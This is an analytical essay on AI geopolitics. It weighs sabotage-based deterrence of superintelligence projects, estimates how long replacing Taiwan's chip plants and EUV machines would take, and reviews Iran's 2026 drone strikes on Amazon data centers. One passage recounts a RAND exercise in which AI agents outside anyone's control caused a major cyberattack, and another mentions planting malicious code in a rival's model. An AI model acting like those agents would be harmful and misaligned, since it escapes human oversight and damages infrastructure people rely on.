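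They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise red line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. If a state crossed an unclear line, a minor act of sabotage could serve as a warning.

The cyberattack example shows that ambiguity can work, but everyone would notice a power grid failure. Automated research is a matter of degree and happens out of sight, so a state could cross a rival's line without realizing it. MAIM seems most workable if the final stage takes months or a few years. Nobody would have time to respond if it were much faster, and if it were much slower, rivals could probably keep up and would have little reason to attack. Regular talks would help in the middle case. AI was on the agenda for Xi Jinping's visit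 to the White House in September 2026 (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*).

### Credibility and protected projects

A threat deters only if the other side believes it. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney adds that China has issued many "final warnings" that were followed by little action, so American leaders might assume it was bluffing again.

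Hendrycks and Khoja point out that cyber commands routinely prepare to disrupt rivals' technology. Attitudes could also change, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also note that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. This last point answers much of Mazarr's objection for American AI, because China could attack Taiwan's chip plants instead.

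The most credible threats are the least damaging. A threat of cyberattack is credible because states already carry out cyberattacks against each other, but the victim might recover quickly. Missile strikes on American data centers could do lasting harm, but the threat is less credible because China would have to fear severe retaliation for that harm. An attack on Taiwan's chip plants falls somewhere between the two in both credibility and damage, though it could also bring the United States into a war.

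Rehman and colleagues doubt that even a believable threat would deter a determined rival. A country loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or a rival sabotages it, so it might as well carry on and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat could still push a rival towards less dangerous methods and force it to spend money on protection. Carrying on despite repeated warnings would also expose its intentions. Their case is stronger if giving up the race does not mean giving up AI. In the example above, a country that holds back still has an even chance of coming first, with less risk. If the only alternative to racing were permanent inferiority, the objection would be much harder to answer.

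A country might instead protect its projects by moving data centers underground or spreading training across many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja think this would take so much time and money that the country would fall behind. Frontier data centers are also hard to hide because they are large and give off a lot of heat. If a country fortified them while refusing to negotiate, its rivals would take that as evidence of hostile intentions.

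This is convincing for the next few years. Satellite pictures revealed the rough capacity of Huawei's Horinger site, and a gigawatt site would be even harder to conceal. But pictures of a building do not show what its chips are computing, and a developer that needed less compute could use smaller sites. Sabotage can also matter without destroying a building. Delaney suggests that China could make the US armed forces afraid to rely on an American model by claiming, truthfully or not, to have hidden malicious code in it.

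### Escalation and attribution

Mazarr considers the danger of war MAIM's worst feature, because each side would be threatening to start a war under ambiguous conditions. AI data centers also support the wider economy and the armed forces, so the victim might see an attack on its data centers as larger than the attacker intended.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for superintelligence is itself aggressive and could count as an act of war, so threatening to sabotage it is self-defence. They argue that the alternative may be worse, because a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. Escalating through measures short of war would give all sides a chance to stop.

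The comparison with Iran is weak evidence that limited sabotage between the United States and China would stay limited, because both countries have nuclear weapons with which to answer an attack and Iran has none. Such sabotage might well stay limited anyway, since both would have strong reasons to avoid a war.

An escalation ladder also works only if the victim knows who is attacking. A minor attack can serve as a warning from China only if American leaders know that it came from China. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a project whoever might be responsible. That may be true of deterrence in general, but an attack that is easier to deny is less useful as a warning.

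One of RAND's exercises suggests what could go wrong. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations of AI crises. In a typical session, ten to sixteen people spend two hours playing senior American officials advising the president. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions that began with a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. About a week later in the game, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had caused the attack.

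The victim of covert sabotage may blame the wrong party and retaliate against it. Four role-playing sessions illustrate this problem, but they cannot show what a real government would do. A state that already expected sabotage from its rival might even mistake an accident for an attack.

### How likely such threats are to slow AI

Delaney reduces the case for MAIM to three premises and gives a rough probability for each. China is the saboteur in this version, although the roles could be reversed.

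1. China will expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. That would mean the fall of the Communist Party or the end of China as a great power. Delaney's credence is about 70%.
2. If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. Delaney's credence is about 60%.
3. If both of these happen, the United States will back down rather than risk a third world war. Delaney's credence is again about 60%.

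Multiplying them gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%, which Delaney presents as the chance that such dynamics slow AI by at least six months. But the second premise already includes the six-month delay, so the chance of that delay is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. The 25% is the chance that the United States loses the six months and then backs down, and the other 17% is the chance that it loses them and continues.

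Even the 42% figure leaves out the possibility that fear of sabotage would persuade the United States to slow down, so China would not need to attack. The second premise would then be false, although deterrence would have worked and slowed AI.

Delaney treats the premises as largely independent but acknowledges that the third affects the second, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. Their probabilities can still be multiplied if each one is estimated assuming the earlier premises are true. The third probability should therefore reflect how the United States would behave in situations where China has chosen to attack, which may not be typical.

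Suppose there is a 60% chance that the United States is the kind of country that would back down, and a 60% chance overall that China attacks if it fears losing its power. The results depend on how these two possibilities are related. The middle columns below are invented for illustration.

| Relationship | Chance of attack if the US would back down | Chance of attack if it would not | Attack, then US backs down | Attack, then US presses on |
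|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 25% | 17% |
| China attacks mainly when it expects the US to yield | 80% | 30% | 34% | 8% |
| American determination provokes the attack | 50% | 75% | 21% | 21% |

The chance of a successful attack is 42% in every row, but the chance that the United States presses on ranges from 8% to 21%. The second row is more realistic if Chinese leaders are cautious and well informed. The third fits if both governments believe that whoever gets superintelligence first will dominate the other. China would then be more desperate to stop the United States, which would be more reluctant to back down.

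A little evidence supports the more worrying case. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which China announces a $200 billion effort to reach AGI within twelve months while an American company claims to have reached it already. Participants who believed in a large first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response. A war over Taiwan could link the premises in a similar way. Delaney thinks attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish once fighting had begun, and by then the United States might also be less willing to back down.

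### Two ways to a setback

If MAIM works as its supporters intend, sabotage stays limited and leads to a settlement. China might disrupt a few American training runs, the disruption might alarm both governments, and each might agree to slow down if the other did. Delaney thinks if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI. Few people would have to die, and most chips would survive.

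Most of the delay would then come from the agreement. Sabotage that spared the chip plants might cause little delay on its own, since an undamaged supply chain could replace lost chips within months. An agreement could last for years, but only if each side could check that the other was keeping it. Otherwise each would be tempted to break it first.

Without an agreement, stopping only American projects would not delay AI worldwide for long. If Chinese developers are four months behind and keep going at the same speed, they will reach any capability four months after the Americans would have, even if American work stops for years. The delay could be longer if Chinese progress depends on copying American models.

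If deterrence fails, the delay could be much longer because the damage would be much greater. American leaders might refuse to stop their AI projects, and they might retaliate against Chinese data centers. China might respond by attacking Taiwan's chip plants. Each step could look like a limited reply to the one before, until the two countries were at war. AI development would then slow for everyone who relied on the lost plants, whether or not they had agreed to slow it.

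Delaney's 17% figure is not an estimate of the probability of such a war, because the United States could press on without striking back, for example by moving its work to safer sites. A war could also start after a failed attack that delayed American developers by less than six months, even though the second premise would then be false.

The threat of sabotage might even speed up AI development. Mazarr notes that a country has a reason to hurry if reaching superintelligence before it is attacked would let it prevent the attack. An article from the Australian Lowy Institute describes a similar temptation to launch an unfinished and unsafe AGI before a rival does. MAIM could therefore make AI arrive sooner and increase the danger if a government thought it was close to succeeding.

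### Resilience instead of threats

RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making sabotage less useful. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they want the United States to prepare its AI industry to withstand attack and to develop defences against new AI-enabled weapons. Like MAIM, their strategy draws on the Cold War, but it takes a different lesson, that the United States should be able to survive a rival's advances without having to stop them. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course the AI race takes, not to win the race or slow it down.

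Mazarr has proposed a related approach called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would improve its intelligence gathering and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. It would also disperse, conceal and defend parts of its AI industry, prepare society for AI-enabled attacks, and keep the ability to retaliate. The plan is based on the expectation that superintelligence will emerge in many small steps and reach different fields at different times. If so, no single moment would give either country complete dominance, and neither would have to rush.

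These proposals conflict with MAIM. Rideout would protect the AI projects that must stay vulnerable for MAIM to work. If the United States dispersed and fortified its data centers, Washington might feel safer, but Beijing might conclude that it was losing its last chance to stop American superintelligence. Mazarr hopes that promises of restraint would ease such fears, but admits that the two governments trust each other too little for promises to be enough. Those promises would matter most if superintelligence arrived suddenly, but they would also be under the greatest strain then.

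Resilience looks safer to rely on than threats of sabotage. It does not require either side to guess correctly when to attack, and it would still be useful if deterrence failed. MAIM's supporters have the better argument about the period before that resilience exists, when projects are vulnerable to sabotage whether or not anyone approves of it. Advance warnings and agreed inspections could make mistakes less likely during those years, even without a policy of sabotage.

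A resilient AI industry would also make a long delay to AI less likely. Rideout does not slow development in peacetime, and a dispersed industry with spare capacity would lose less in a war. The United States could spread out its data centers much sooner than it could replace Taiwan's chip plants, so the supply of new chips would probably be the last part of the industry to become resilient.

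## The loss of Taiwan's chip plants and the time needed to replace them

A war could stop Taiwan's chip plants without damaging them. A blockade could cut them off from supplies and customers, or they could lose the power, staff or foreign support they need to run. One side could also destroy them. The immediate loss of chips would be about the same in each case, but production might resume within months of a blockade ending, while rebuilding destroyed plants would take years.

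### Blockade, disablement and destruction

China is the only country with an obvious reason to blockade Taiwan. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) describes possibilities ranging from a customs quarantine to a complete blockade. Chips are light enough to fly out if China lets aircraft through, but the plants need a steady supply of chemicals, gases, spare parts and electricity. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and stores only about eleven days' worth of natural gas, which generates close to half of its electricity.

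The blockade would soon affect customers abroad. Chatham House points out that companies can't easily stockpile chips as they do oil, and that a company switching to a different chip may have to change its software and get new certification. If the blockade ended with the plants intact, engineers would first have to restart and check the machines. Finished chips would follow about three months later, because an advanced wafer, the silicon disc from which chips are cut, spends roughly that long in a fab.

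Several parties could make the plants unusable. China could damage the power grid or attack computer networks. Western governments could order suppliers to withdraw, and ASML can reportedly switch off its EUV machines remotely. Even if it did not, the machines would eventually stop without ASML's parts and engineers. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would make the company's plants inoperable because they depend on outside suppliers.

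The length of such a stoppage depends mostly on who controls Taiwan afterwards. If it stayed independent, suppliers would probably return quickly. If China occupied it, they might stay away for years, and the plants could become obsolete even without physical damage.

China might attack Taiwan's chip plants to deprive American companies of chips, and the United States or Taiwan might destroy the plants to keep China from getting them. The plants could also be destroyed by accident. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts that one side or the other will destroy much of Taiwan's chip industry if a shooting war breaks out.

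### The debate over deliberate denial

In 2021 two American scholars, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded, in the hope of deterring an invasion by making conquest less valuable. Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, said in 2023 that the United States and its allies would never let the plants fall into Chinese hands. Taiwanese officials rejected the idea. Chiu Kuo-cheng, then defence minister, said Taiwan's armed forces would not tolerate anyone blowing up the plants. Chen Ming-tong, the head of the National Security Bureau, had earlier said destroying them was unnecessary because China could not run them without foreign suppliers.

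Chen's objection is strong. If foreign companies can make the plants useless by withholding parts and service, demolishing them would do little more than prevent China from restarting them later. The threat of demolition is also a weak deterrent, because China wanted Taiwan long before the plants existed.

Demolition could also hurt the United States more than China. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview that if TSMC's engineers escaped and someone destroyed the plants, China would have a more self-sufficient chip industry than the rest of the world. The engineers would still know how to make chips, but they would need a long time to rebuild in Arizona or elsewhere what TSMC had built over many years.

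Disabling the machines would prevent China from using them but might allow them to be restarted after the war. That is better for the United States than demolishing the plants, unless American leaders expect China to keep the island and eventually learn to run them. In that case they might destroy the plants, and production that could have resumed after a peace settlement would not resume until new plants were ready.

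### Evidence from earthquakes, fires and power cuts

Chip plants are easy to interrupt. The layers of an advanced chip must line up to within about 3 nanometres, according to Patel, so even a small shift in a machine can ruin its output. A brief loss of power or clean air can spoil thousands of unfinished wafers. The table shows the output and money lost in several accidents in Taiwan and Japan, using the companies' own figures.

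| Event | Damage | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake in central Taiwan, September 1999 | Power failure and broken equipment at the chip plants in Hsinchu | Most plants running again within a few weeks |
| Earthquake in eastern Japan, March 2011 | Damage to the building and machines of Renesas's Naka plant | Nearly three months until production restarted, about six until supply returned to its earlier level |
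| Power cut at Yokkaichi, Japan, June 2019 | Thirteen minutes without power cost Western Digital about 6 exabytes of flash memory | About a month |
| Fire at Renesas's Naka plant, March 2021 | Fire in about 600 square metres of clean room ruined 23 machines | Four weeks until production restarted, about 100 days to regain full capacity |
| Earthquake in eastern Taiwan, April 2024 | TSMC lost about NT$3 billion ($92 million) after insurance | Over 70% of TSMC's machines back within ten hours |
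| Earthquake in southern Taiwan, January 2025 | TSMC scrapped wafers and lost about NT$5.3 billion ($160 million) after insurance | Most production back within days |

TSMC recovered quickly in 2024 because it has spent decades preparing for earthquakes and its most valuable machines escaped serious damage. The 2021 fire is a better guide to the effects of physical destruction. It burned only a small part of one plant, which makes older and simpler chips than TSMC's, but still reduced output for more than three months.

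War would be worse than any of these accidents. After the 2011 earthquake, Japanese carmakers sent as many as 2,500 people a day to help repair the Naka plant, and suppliers could deliver whatever it needed. In a war, ports and airports might close, foreign engineers might refuse to come, and a repaired plant might be hit again. Many plants would also need the same scarce machines at once. Unlike an earthquake, though, a war may come with some warning. If engineers had time to shut down the machines carefully, they would save many of them from the damage caused by a sudden loss of power, but not from a direct hit.

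### What would remain outside Taiwan

The most useful surviving plant for American AI companies would be TSMC's in Arizona. TSMC originally planned its first plant there for 20,000 wafers a month, or 240,000 a year. Patel estimates that one gigawatt of data centers using the Nvidia generation due in late 2026 requires about 61,000 wafers of logic chips, most of them from TSMC's 3-nanometre process. The first Arizona plant could therefore supply at most 4 gigawatts of data centers a year. It would supply less in practice, because it uses an older 4-nanometre process and has other customers.

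Nvidia's expected output for 2026 would need up to 19 gigawatts at Colossus 2's ratio of computing to power, so Arizona's plants could replace perhaps a fifth of it. That assumes someone could package the chips, but Arizona relies on Taiwan for packaging and, as Powers-Riggs and Bresnick note, for research and development. A contributor to the industry forum SemiWiki says that a packaging plant takes two years to build, as long as a fab in Taiwan. Intel's advanced packaging plants in the United States and Amkor's operations in South Korea could take over part of the work, but designs made for TSMC's packaging method would have to be adapted and retested.

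TSMC's first Japanese plant, in Kumamoto, would do little directly to replace Taiwan's AI processors. TSMC planned for it to process 55,000 wafers a month, more than twice as many as its first Arizona plant, but it makes 12- to 28-nanometre chips for products such as cars and cameras. That technology is several generations too old for leading AI processors, although data centers and chipmaking machines also contain many simple chips.

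Samsung and Intel have the technology to make advanced AI chips, though Borecraft's *The three foundries (Intel, Samsung, TSMC) aren’t running the same race anymore* describes Samsung as still concentrating on its yield, the share of chips that work. The harder problem is that few AI companies have designed chips for them to make, though Samsung makes one of Nvidia's newer AI chips and has signed a large deal with Elon Musk to make robot chips in Texas.

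To move an existing chip to Samsung, Nvidia would have to win production capacity from Samsung's other customers, redesign the chip for Samsung's process, order new masks (the stencils that carry its pattern) and fix the faults in the early batches. That takes years in peacetime. Emergency contracts and government orders could secure the capacity sooner, but the engineering would still take time.

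Patel expects that if Taiwan is lost, Intel and Samsung could supply chips for about 10 to 20 gigawatts a year around the end of the decade, compared with hundreds of gigawatts a year with Taiwan. Even the low end is close to what all the world's AI chips drew at the start of 2026, which was a little over 10 gigawatts. A war in 2027 would leave much less than Patel's figure at first, because Samsung and Intel would not yet have expanded production or adapted the main chip designs.

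China would keep SMIC, Huawei's main domestic source of logic dies. If a Taiwan war damaged neither SMIC nor China's memory makers, China would have a larger share of a much smaller supply of AI chips. But Huawei's output is so far below Nvidia's that Chinese production could not come close to replacing Taiwan's for many years.

### If the war reaches South Korea or China

Chips from any surviving logic plant would still need high-bandwidth memory, most of which comes from South Korea. Micron, the third supplier after SK Hynix and Samsung, is American but makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan. Patel estimates that each gigawatt requires 170,000 memory wafers, almost three times the number of logic wafers.

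A war that cut off South Korea as well as Taiwan would stop most AI chip production even if Arizona and Intel were untouched. Intel could go on making processors, but most AI chips would lack the memory they were designed for. The war would also cut off most of Samsung's advanced logic plants, leaving mainly its sites in Texas. South Korean companies are expanding fast, which makes them an even larger part of the supply chain. *ASML Plans 60 Plus EUV Systems in 2026 as Memory Expansion Accelerates* (2026) reports that South Korea provided 45% of ASML's revenue in the first quarter of 2026.

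The United States might respond to the destruction of TSMC's fabs by attacking Chinese ones. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* gives Chinese fabs a good chance of surviving if the war isn't mainly about AI. It also considers a scenario in which China disables American fabs, for example by cyberattack, and the United States retaliates. Production of advanced chips might then nearly stop worldwide, which would make the larger American stock of existing chips a bigger advantage.

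China would find it much harder than the United States to rebuild. It can't buy EUV machines and depends on foreign suppliers for most of its older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. China bought a third of the machines, of every type, that ASML sold in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*. Those sales would stop in a war. Tom's Hardware reported in August 2026 that Chinese toolmakers were aiming to make five DUV machines a year, and that China's EUV prototype had not produced any chips. If attacks destroyed 50 DUV machines and Chinese makers did no better than that target, replacing them would take ten years, though China would try to speed up from its low starting output.

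### How to rebuild a fab

TSMC's chief executive, Wei, told investors that a new fab takes two to three years to build, so the $52 billion to $56 billion the company planned to spend in 2026 would add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027, according to Stratechery. The main benefit would come in 2028 and 2029. By contrast, Amazon has built data centers in as little as eight months, Patel says.

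**Site and building.** A fab needs stable ground, large amounts of water and power, and a building that keeps out dust and vibration. TSMC started construction in Kumamoto in April 2022 and mass production in December 2024, less than three years later. Its first Arizona plant took closer to four years, partly because of a shortage of skilled workers. After a war, companies could save time by using land they own in Arizona, Texas or Ohio and finishing plants already under construction. Those projects would probably bring the first new capacity, so the number of half-built plants at the start of a war is quite important.

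**Machines.** ASML assembles each EUV machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer on several aircraft and reassembles it. Installing and calibrating one took up to six months, according to AnandTech's *TSMC*, which drew on a 2018 visit to a chipmaker. heise online's *Lithography systems* says that more than a year passes between the delivery of a lithography machine and the sale of the first chips from a new production line. A fab also needs many other machines, which deposit material on wafers and etch, clean and inspect them. Most come from the United States, Japan and Europe, but a long wait for any of them could delay the whole plant.

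Replacement plants would need experienced staff. TSMC learned how much experience matters from WaferTech, its first American plant, in the 1990s. It expected costs similar to Taiwan's but met one surprise after another. Operations took four years to get back to normal, according to SemiAnalysis' *TSMC overseas fabs a success*, and even then profit margins were 20–25% below those on the same products in Taiwan. TSMC now has much more experience of building abroad, but it has also been able to send its best engineers from Taiwan whenever something went wrong. A new plant would lose that help if those engineers were dead, trapped or working for an occupier.

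An advanced wafer goes through thousands of steps, and small errors at any of them can ruin the chips on it. Engineers improve the yield, the share of chips that work, by making wafers, finding the faults and adjusting the machines. Copying a process that already works is faster than inventing one. If TSMC's process data survived outside Taiwan and enough of its engineers escaped, a new plant might reach good yields within a year of receiving its machines. Without the data and engineers, Intel and Samsung would have to rely on their own processes, and chip designers would have to adapt their designs to them.

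Companies can order machines and train staff while builders finish the plant, so one new fab might still be ready within three or four years of a war. Replacing all of Taiwan's fabs would take longer, because the new fabs would compete for the same machines and engineers.

### The EUV bottleneck

The time needed to replace lost EUV machines is roughly

*T = N / (s × Q)*,

where *N* is the number of machines lost, *Q* is ASML's yearly output and *s* is the share of that output that goes to replacing them.

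There is no public count of the EUV machines in Taiwan, but TSMC's total gives a fair idea. According to Tom's Hardware's *How TSMC managed to increase efficiency of ASML's EUV tools*, TSMC had 130 in mid-2024, 56% of all those installed worldwide, and now probably has about 200. ASML's shipments support this estimate. ASML shipped about 20 machines in the second half of 2024 and, according to Overclock3D's *ASML targets 25%+ increase in EUV machine shipments*, 48 in 2025. It can make about 65 in 2026. If TSMC took 56% of all these machines, it would have about 204 by the end of 2026. The first Arizona plant would need fewer than ten for its planned output, so 200 is a reasonable round number for Taiwan.

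In July 2026, ASML (2026) said it would raise its capacity for standard EUV machines by 30% in 2027, which means about 85 machines, and was looking into another 30% for 2028, which would bring it to about 110. A few months earlier, Patel had expected output to reach little more than 100 a year by the end of the decade, even with aggressive expansion. But by October, ASML was saying that its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026).

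The table shows how long it would take to deliver 200 replacement machines if Taiwan lost its own at the end of 2026. In the right-hand column, memory makers and other customers still receive half of ASML's output. That is realistic without government intervention, since memory accounted for 51% of ASML's shipments in early 2026.

| ASML's output after the war begins | All machines go to replacement | Half go to replacement |
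|---|---|---|
| Grows as planned: 85 in 2027, then 110 a year | 2.0 years | 3.9 years |
| Stays at 65 a year | 3.1 years | 6.2 years |
| Falls by half, to about 33 a year | 6.2 years | 12.3 years |

Installation and the first production run would add about a year. The replacement time depends more on ASML's output and on who gets the machines than on exactly how many are lost. If Taiwan had 160 machines instead of 200, each time in the table would fall by about a fifth. Losing half of ASML's output would double the time needed at steady production.

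ASML's output could also fall. The company makes some modules and measuring systems in Taiwan, South Korea and China, according to its 2025 tax report. Its machines also contain many Taiwanese chips, so losing Taiwan would make it harder to build the machines needed to replace Taiwan's chip plants. Patel describes this circular problem, but adds that lithography machines don't need the most advanced chips. With fewer than a hundred machines a year to supply, governments could reserve enough chips for ASML if they acted early. The specialized parts would be harder to replace. Few people know how to make the mirrors, which come from the German company Zeiss, and nobody could quickly train many more.

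The number of machines needed also depends on how well they work. New EUV machines process more wafers than the first ones did, so fewer than 200 might be enough. But TSMC gets unusually good results from its machines, and a less experienced company might need more of them to make the same number of chips. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC doubled each machine's daily wafer output between 2019 and 2024, partly by refining its own materials and maintenance.

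AI companies would not have to wait for all 200 machines to be replaced. On Patel's figures, an EUV machine can make about 590,000 passes over a wafer each year. The logic chips for a gigawatt of new data centers need about 1.2 million passes, or a year's work for two machines. Nvidia's expected 2026 output, at up to 19 gigawatts, would need about 40 machines for its logic chips. Doubling that to allow for Google, Amazon and others gives 80, which is less than ASML plans to make in 2027. The other machines in Taiwan make chips for phones, computers and many other products, or provide capacity for AI to grow.

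If governments gave AI priority, a shortage of EUV machines alone would not keep AI chip production below its 2026 level for many years. Shortages of plants, packaging capacity and experienced staff would probably delay the recovery for longer. The supply of EUV machines would become the main limit when the industry tried to return to the growth it had expected before the war.

Money would limit rebuilding less than the supply of EUV machines would. Buying 200 of them at $300 million to $400 million each would cost $60 billion to $80 billion, while a single gigawatt of AI data centers costs about $50 billion. The plants around the machines would cost much more. Governments and AI companies could still afford to rebuild if they still wanted the chips, but they could not buy 200 machines at once at any price.

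Replacement would take longer if the war also destroyed South Korea's plants. If TSMC had about 204 EUV machines at the end of 2026, around 160 would be elsewhere. Suppose 100 of those were in South Korea. Replacing about 300 machines would take three years if ASML expanded production as planned and every new machine replaced a lost one, or 4.6 years at a steady 65 a year. But ASML would have lost two of its biggest groups of customers and some of its own suppliers, so it might not achieve either rate.

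### Why published estimates differ so much

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites two estimates. One is that other companies would take 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and the other is that world microprocessor production would fall to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years". These measure different things, so they contradict each other less than they seem to.

| Estimate | What it measures | What it leaves out or assumes |
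|---|---|---|
| 20 months | Time for competitors to match TSMC's technology | Leaves out the time needed to match its volume |
| 2 to 3 years | Time to build one fab in peacetime | Assumes that machines and skilled staff are available |
| 3 to 7 years | Time to replace 200 EUV machines and start production, if ASML's output does not fall | Assumes that the new plants are ready when the machines arrive |
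| About 15 years | Time for world chip production to recover fully | Assumes very slow replacement of plants, machines and skills |
| Decades | Time to build alternative sources of supply, with Europe particularly in mind | Concerns peacetime diversification, with limited money and political support |

The 20-month estimate is probably too short for AI. Intel and Samsung have already come close to TSMC's technology in some respects, but TSMC has also grown, and a competitor that can make an equally good chip may still be unable to make millions of them. The estimate would be more useful as a guide to when the first good substitutes might appear.

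The 15-year estimate dates from 2022, and some of its assumptions no longer hold. TSMC had not yet opened its Arizona plant, and the AI boom had not yet given governments and technology companies such strong reasons to pay for new fabs. EUV machines were also much scarcer. AnandTech estimated that ASML had shipped about 71 in total by mid-2020, and ASML can now make nearly that many in a year. The comparison with the early 2000s also seems too pessimistic. Samsung, Intel and many makers of older chips would keep producing through a war confined to Taiwan, unless a shortage of Taiwanese inputs stopped them.

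Part of the reasoning behind the estimate was that Taiwan's engineers would be harder to replace than its buildings, and that outsiders would need about a decade to relearn what TSMC knows. Nothing since 2022 has made that concern obsolete, though every TSMC plant that opens abroad spreads some of the knowledge. Chatham House's "decades" are a poor guide to wartime rebuilding because governments that are slow to pay for precautions against a crisis may spend far more freely once it has happened.

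If a war destroyed Taiwan's advanced plants but spared South Korea and ASML, the world could probably return to its 2026 output of AI chips in about three to five years. Replacing all of Taiwan's advanced output might take five to eight years. These rough estimates assume that enough engineers survive and that fighting ends within months. If the war also reached South Korea or badly disrupted ASML, recovery could take a decade or more, and the 15-year estimate would no longer look extreme.

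## Attacks on data centers

Destroying data centers would set AI back much further if Taiwan's chip plants were gone too. The best evidence of what happens when a state attacks data centers comes from the 2026 Iran war, when Iranian drones hit facilities of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American bases. Before dawn on 1 March, Shahed drones struck two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). A third, in Bahrain, was damaged when a drone came down nearby, though Iran may not have been aiming at that one. According to Murphy's *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers*, no country had deliberately attacked commercial data centers in wartime before. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked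 Amazon for supporting the US military.

AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, which are groups of data centers kept apart so that a single failure does not stop them all. Abuwasel (2026) reports in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* that the first strikes crippled two of the UAE's three zones and one in Bahrain. Customers who had prepared to lose one UAE zone lost two at once.

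The explosions damaged the buildings and cut off their power, and in some places water used to fight fires ruined more equipment. Cooling systems also failed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*. Some customers' systems in the UAE kept running, but AWS urged everyone to move to other regions and restore their data from backups. It suspended billing and said operations would take several months to return to normal.

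Iran struck Bahrain again a few weeks later, and the last reported strike came in early April. By then a second zone in Bahrain had failed, which took the whole region offline, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026).

On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones and replacing equipment, but had no date for restoring service. It promised another update on Bahrain in early 2027. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach.

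The war explains some of the delay. Tom's Hardware pointed out that new strikes could undo any repairs and that replacement chips were scarce. Amazon may also have had little reason to hurry once its customers had left. Its Gulf data centers were part of a $5.3 billion regional investment (Leeds Beckett University, 2026), while the company planned to spend $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). A company that had lost its main training site would probably work faster.

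The attack was very cheap for the damage it did. Most estimates put the price of a Shahed in the tens of thousands of dollars. The gap between the cost of the attack and the cost of the damage would be greater at an AI site. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the capital cost of an AI data center at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which is the power that goes to the computing equipment. Each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, draws about 147 megawatts, of which roughly 105 megawatts is IT power, so each would cost about $4 billion.

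But the Gulf sites were only a few hundred kilometres from Iran, while the largest American AI sites are thousands of kilometres from China. To attack them, China would need long-range weapons or people already inside the United States. Distance does not fully protect them, since Ukraine hit air bases deep inside Russia in 2025 with drones it had smuggled into the country. Still, a Chinese attack on the American mainland would be far harder than Iran's attack on its neighbours and would probably bring far worse retaliation.

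The strikes also did little to slow AI development, because they hit regional cloud sites rather than the main sites where companies train their leading models. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that even a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the growth of compute, though it could slow data center construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. A later war in the Gulf could do more harm. In mid-2026, Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's Stargate site in the UAE would reach 250,000 H100-equivalents by December 2026 and 2 million by the start of 2028, which is more than any site in the world holds today.

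### When a data center is a lawful target

The law of war permits an attack on an object only if the object makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A data center that processes military intelligence or helps to select targets could well meet this test, according to ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026). The attacker must still take precautions to spare civilians, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain. Labels like "critical" and "essential" have no legal effect, as Just Security explains, so storing a hospital's records does not by itself protect a building. Harm to patients would still count in judging whether an attack was excessive. Cloud computing makes this judgment hard because, as Lawfare notes, software may separate military from civilian data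 stored on the same machines. The Intercept (2026) found it unclear whether any armed force used the sites that Iran hit. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) considers the strikes likely war crimes, and the digital rights group SMEX argues that data centers should not be lawful targets at all.

By this test, striking a data center only to stop a rival from reaching AGI would be hard to justify, because the delay might greatly benefit the attacker years later but would not offer a definite military advantage now. The legal case would be stronger once a war had begun and the data center was running AI for the rival's armed forces.

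### How much a limited attack would leave

In early December 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. It counts buildings as one site if they share an operator or hardware owner and are close together, usually within about 10 kilometres. The five sites with the most compute are all in the United States.

| Site | Owner of the chips | H100-equivalents | IT power |
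|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
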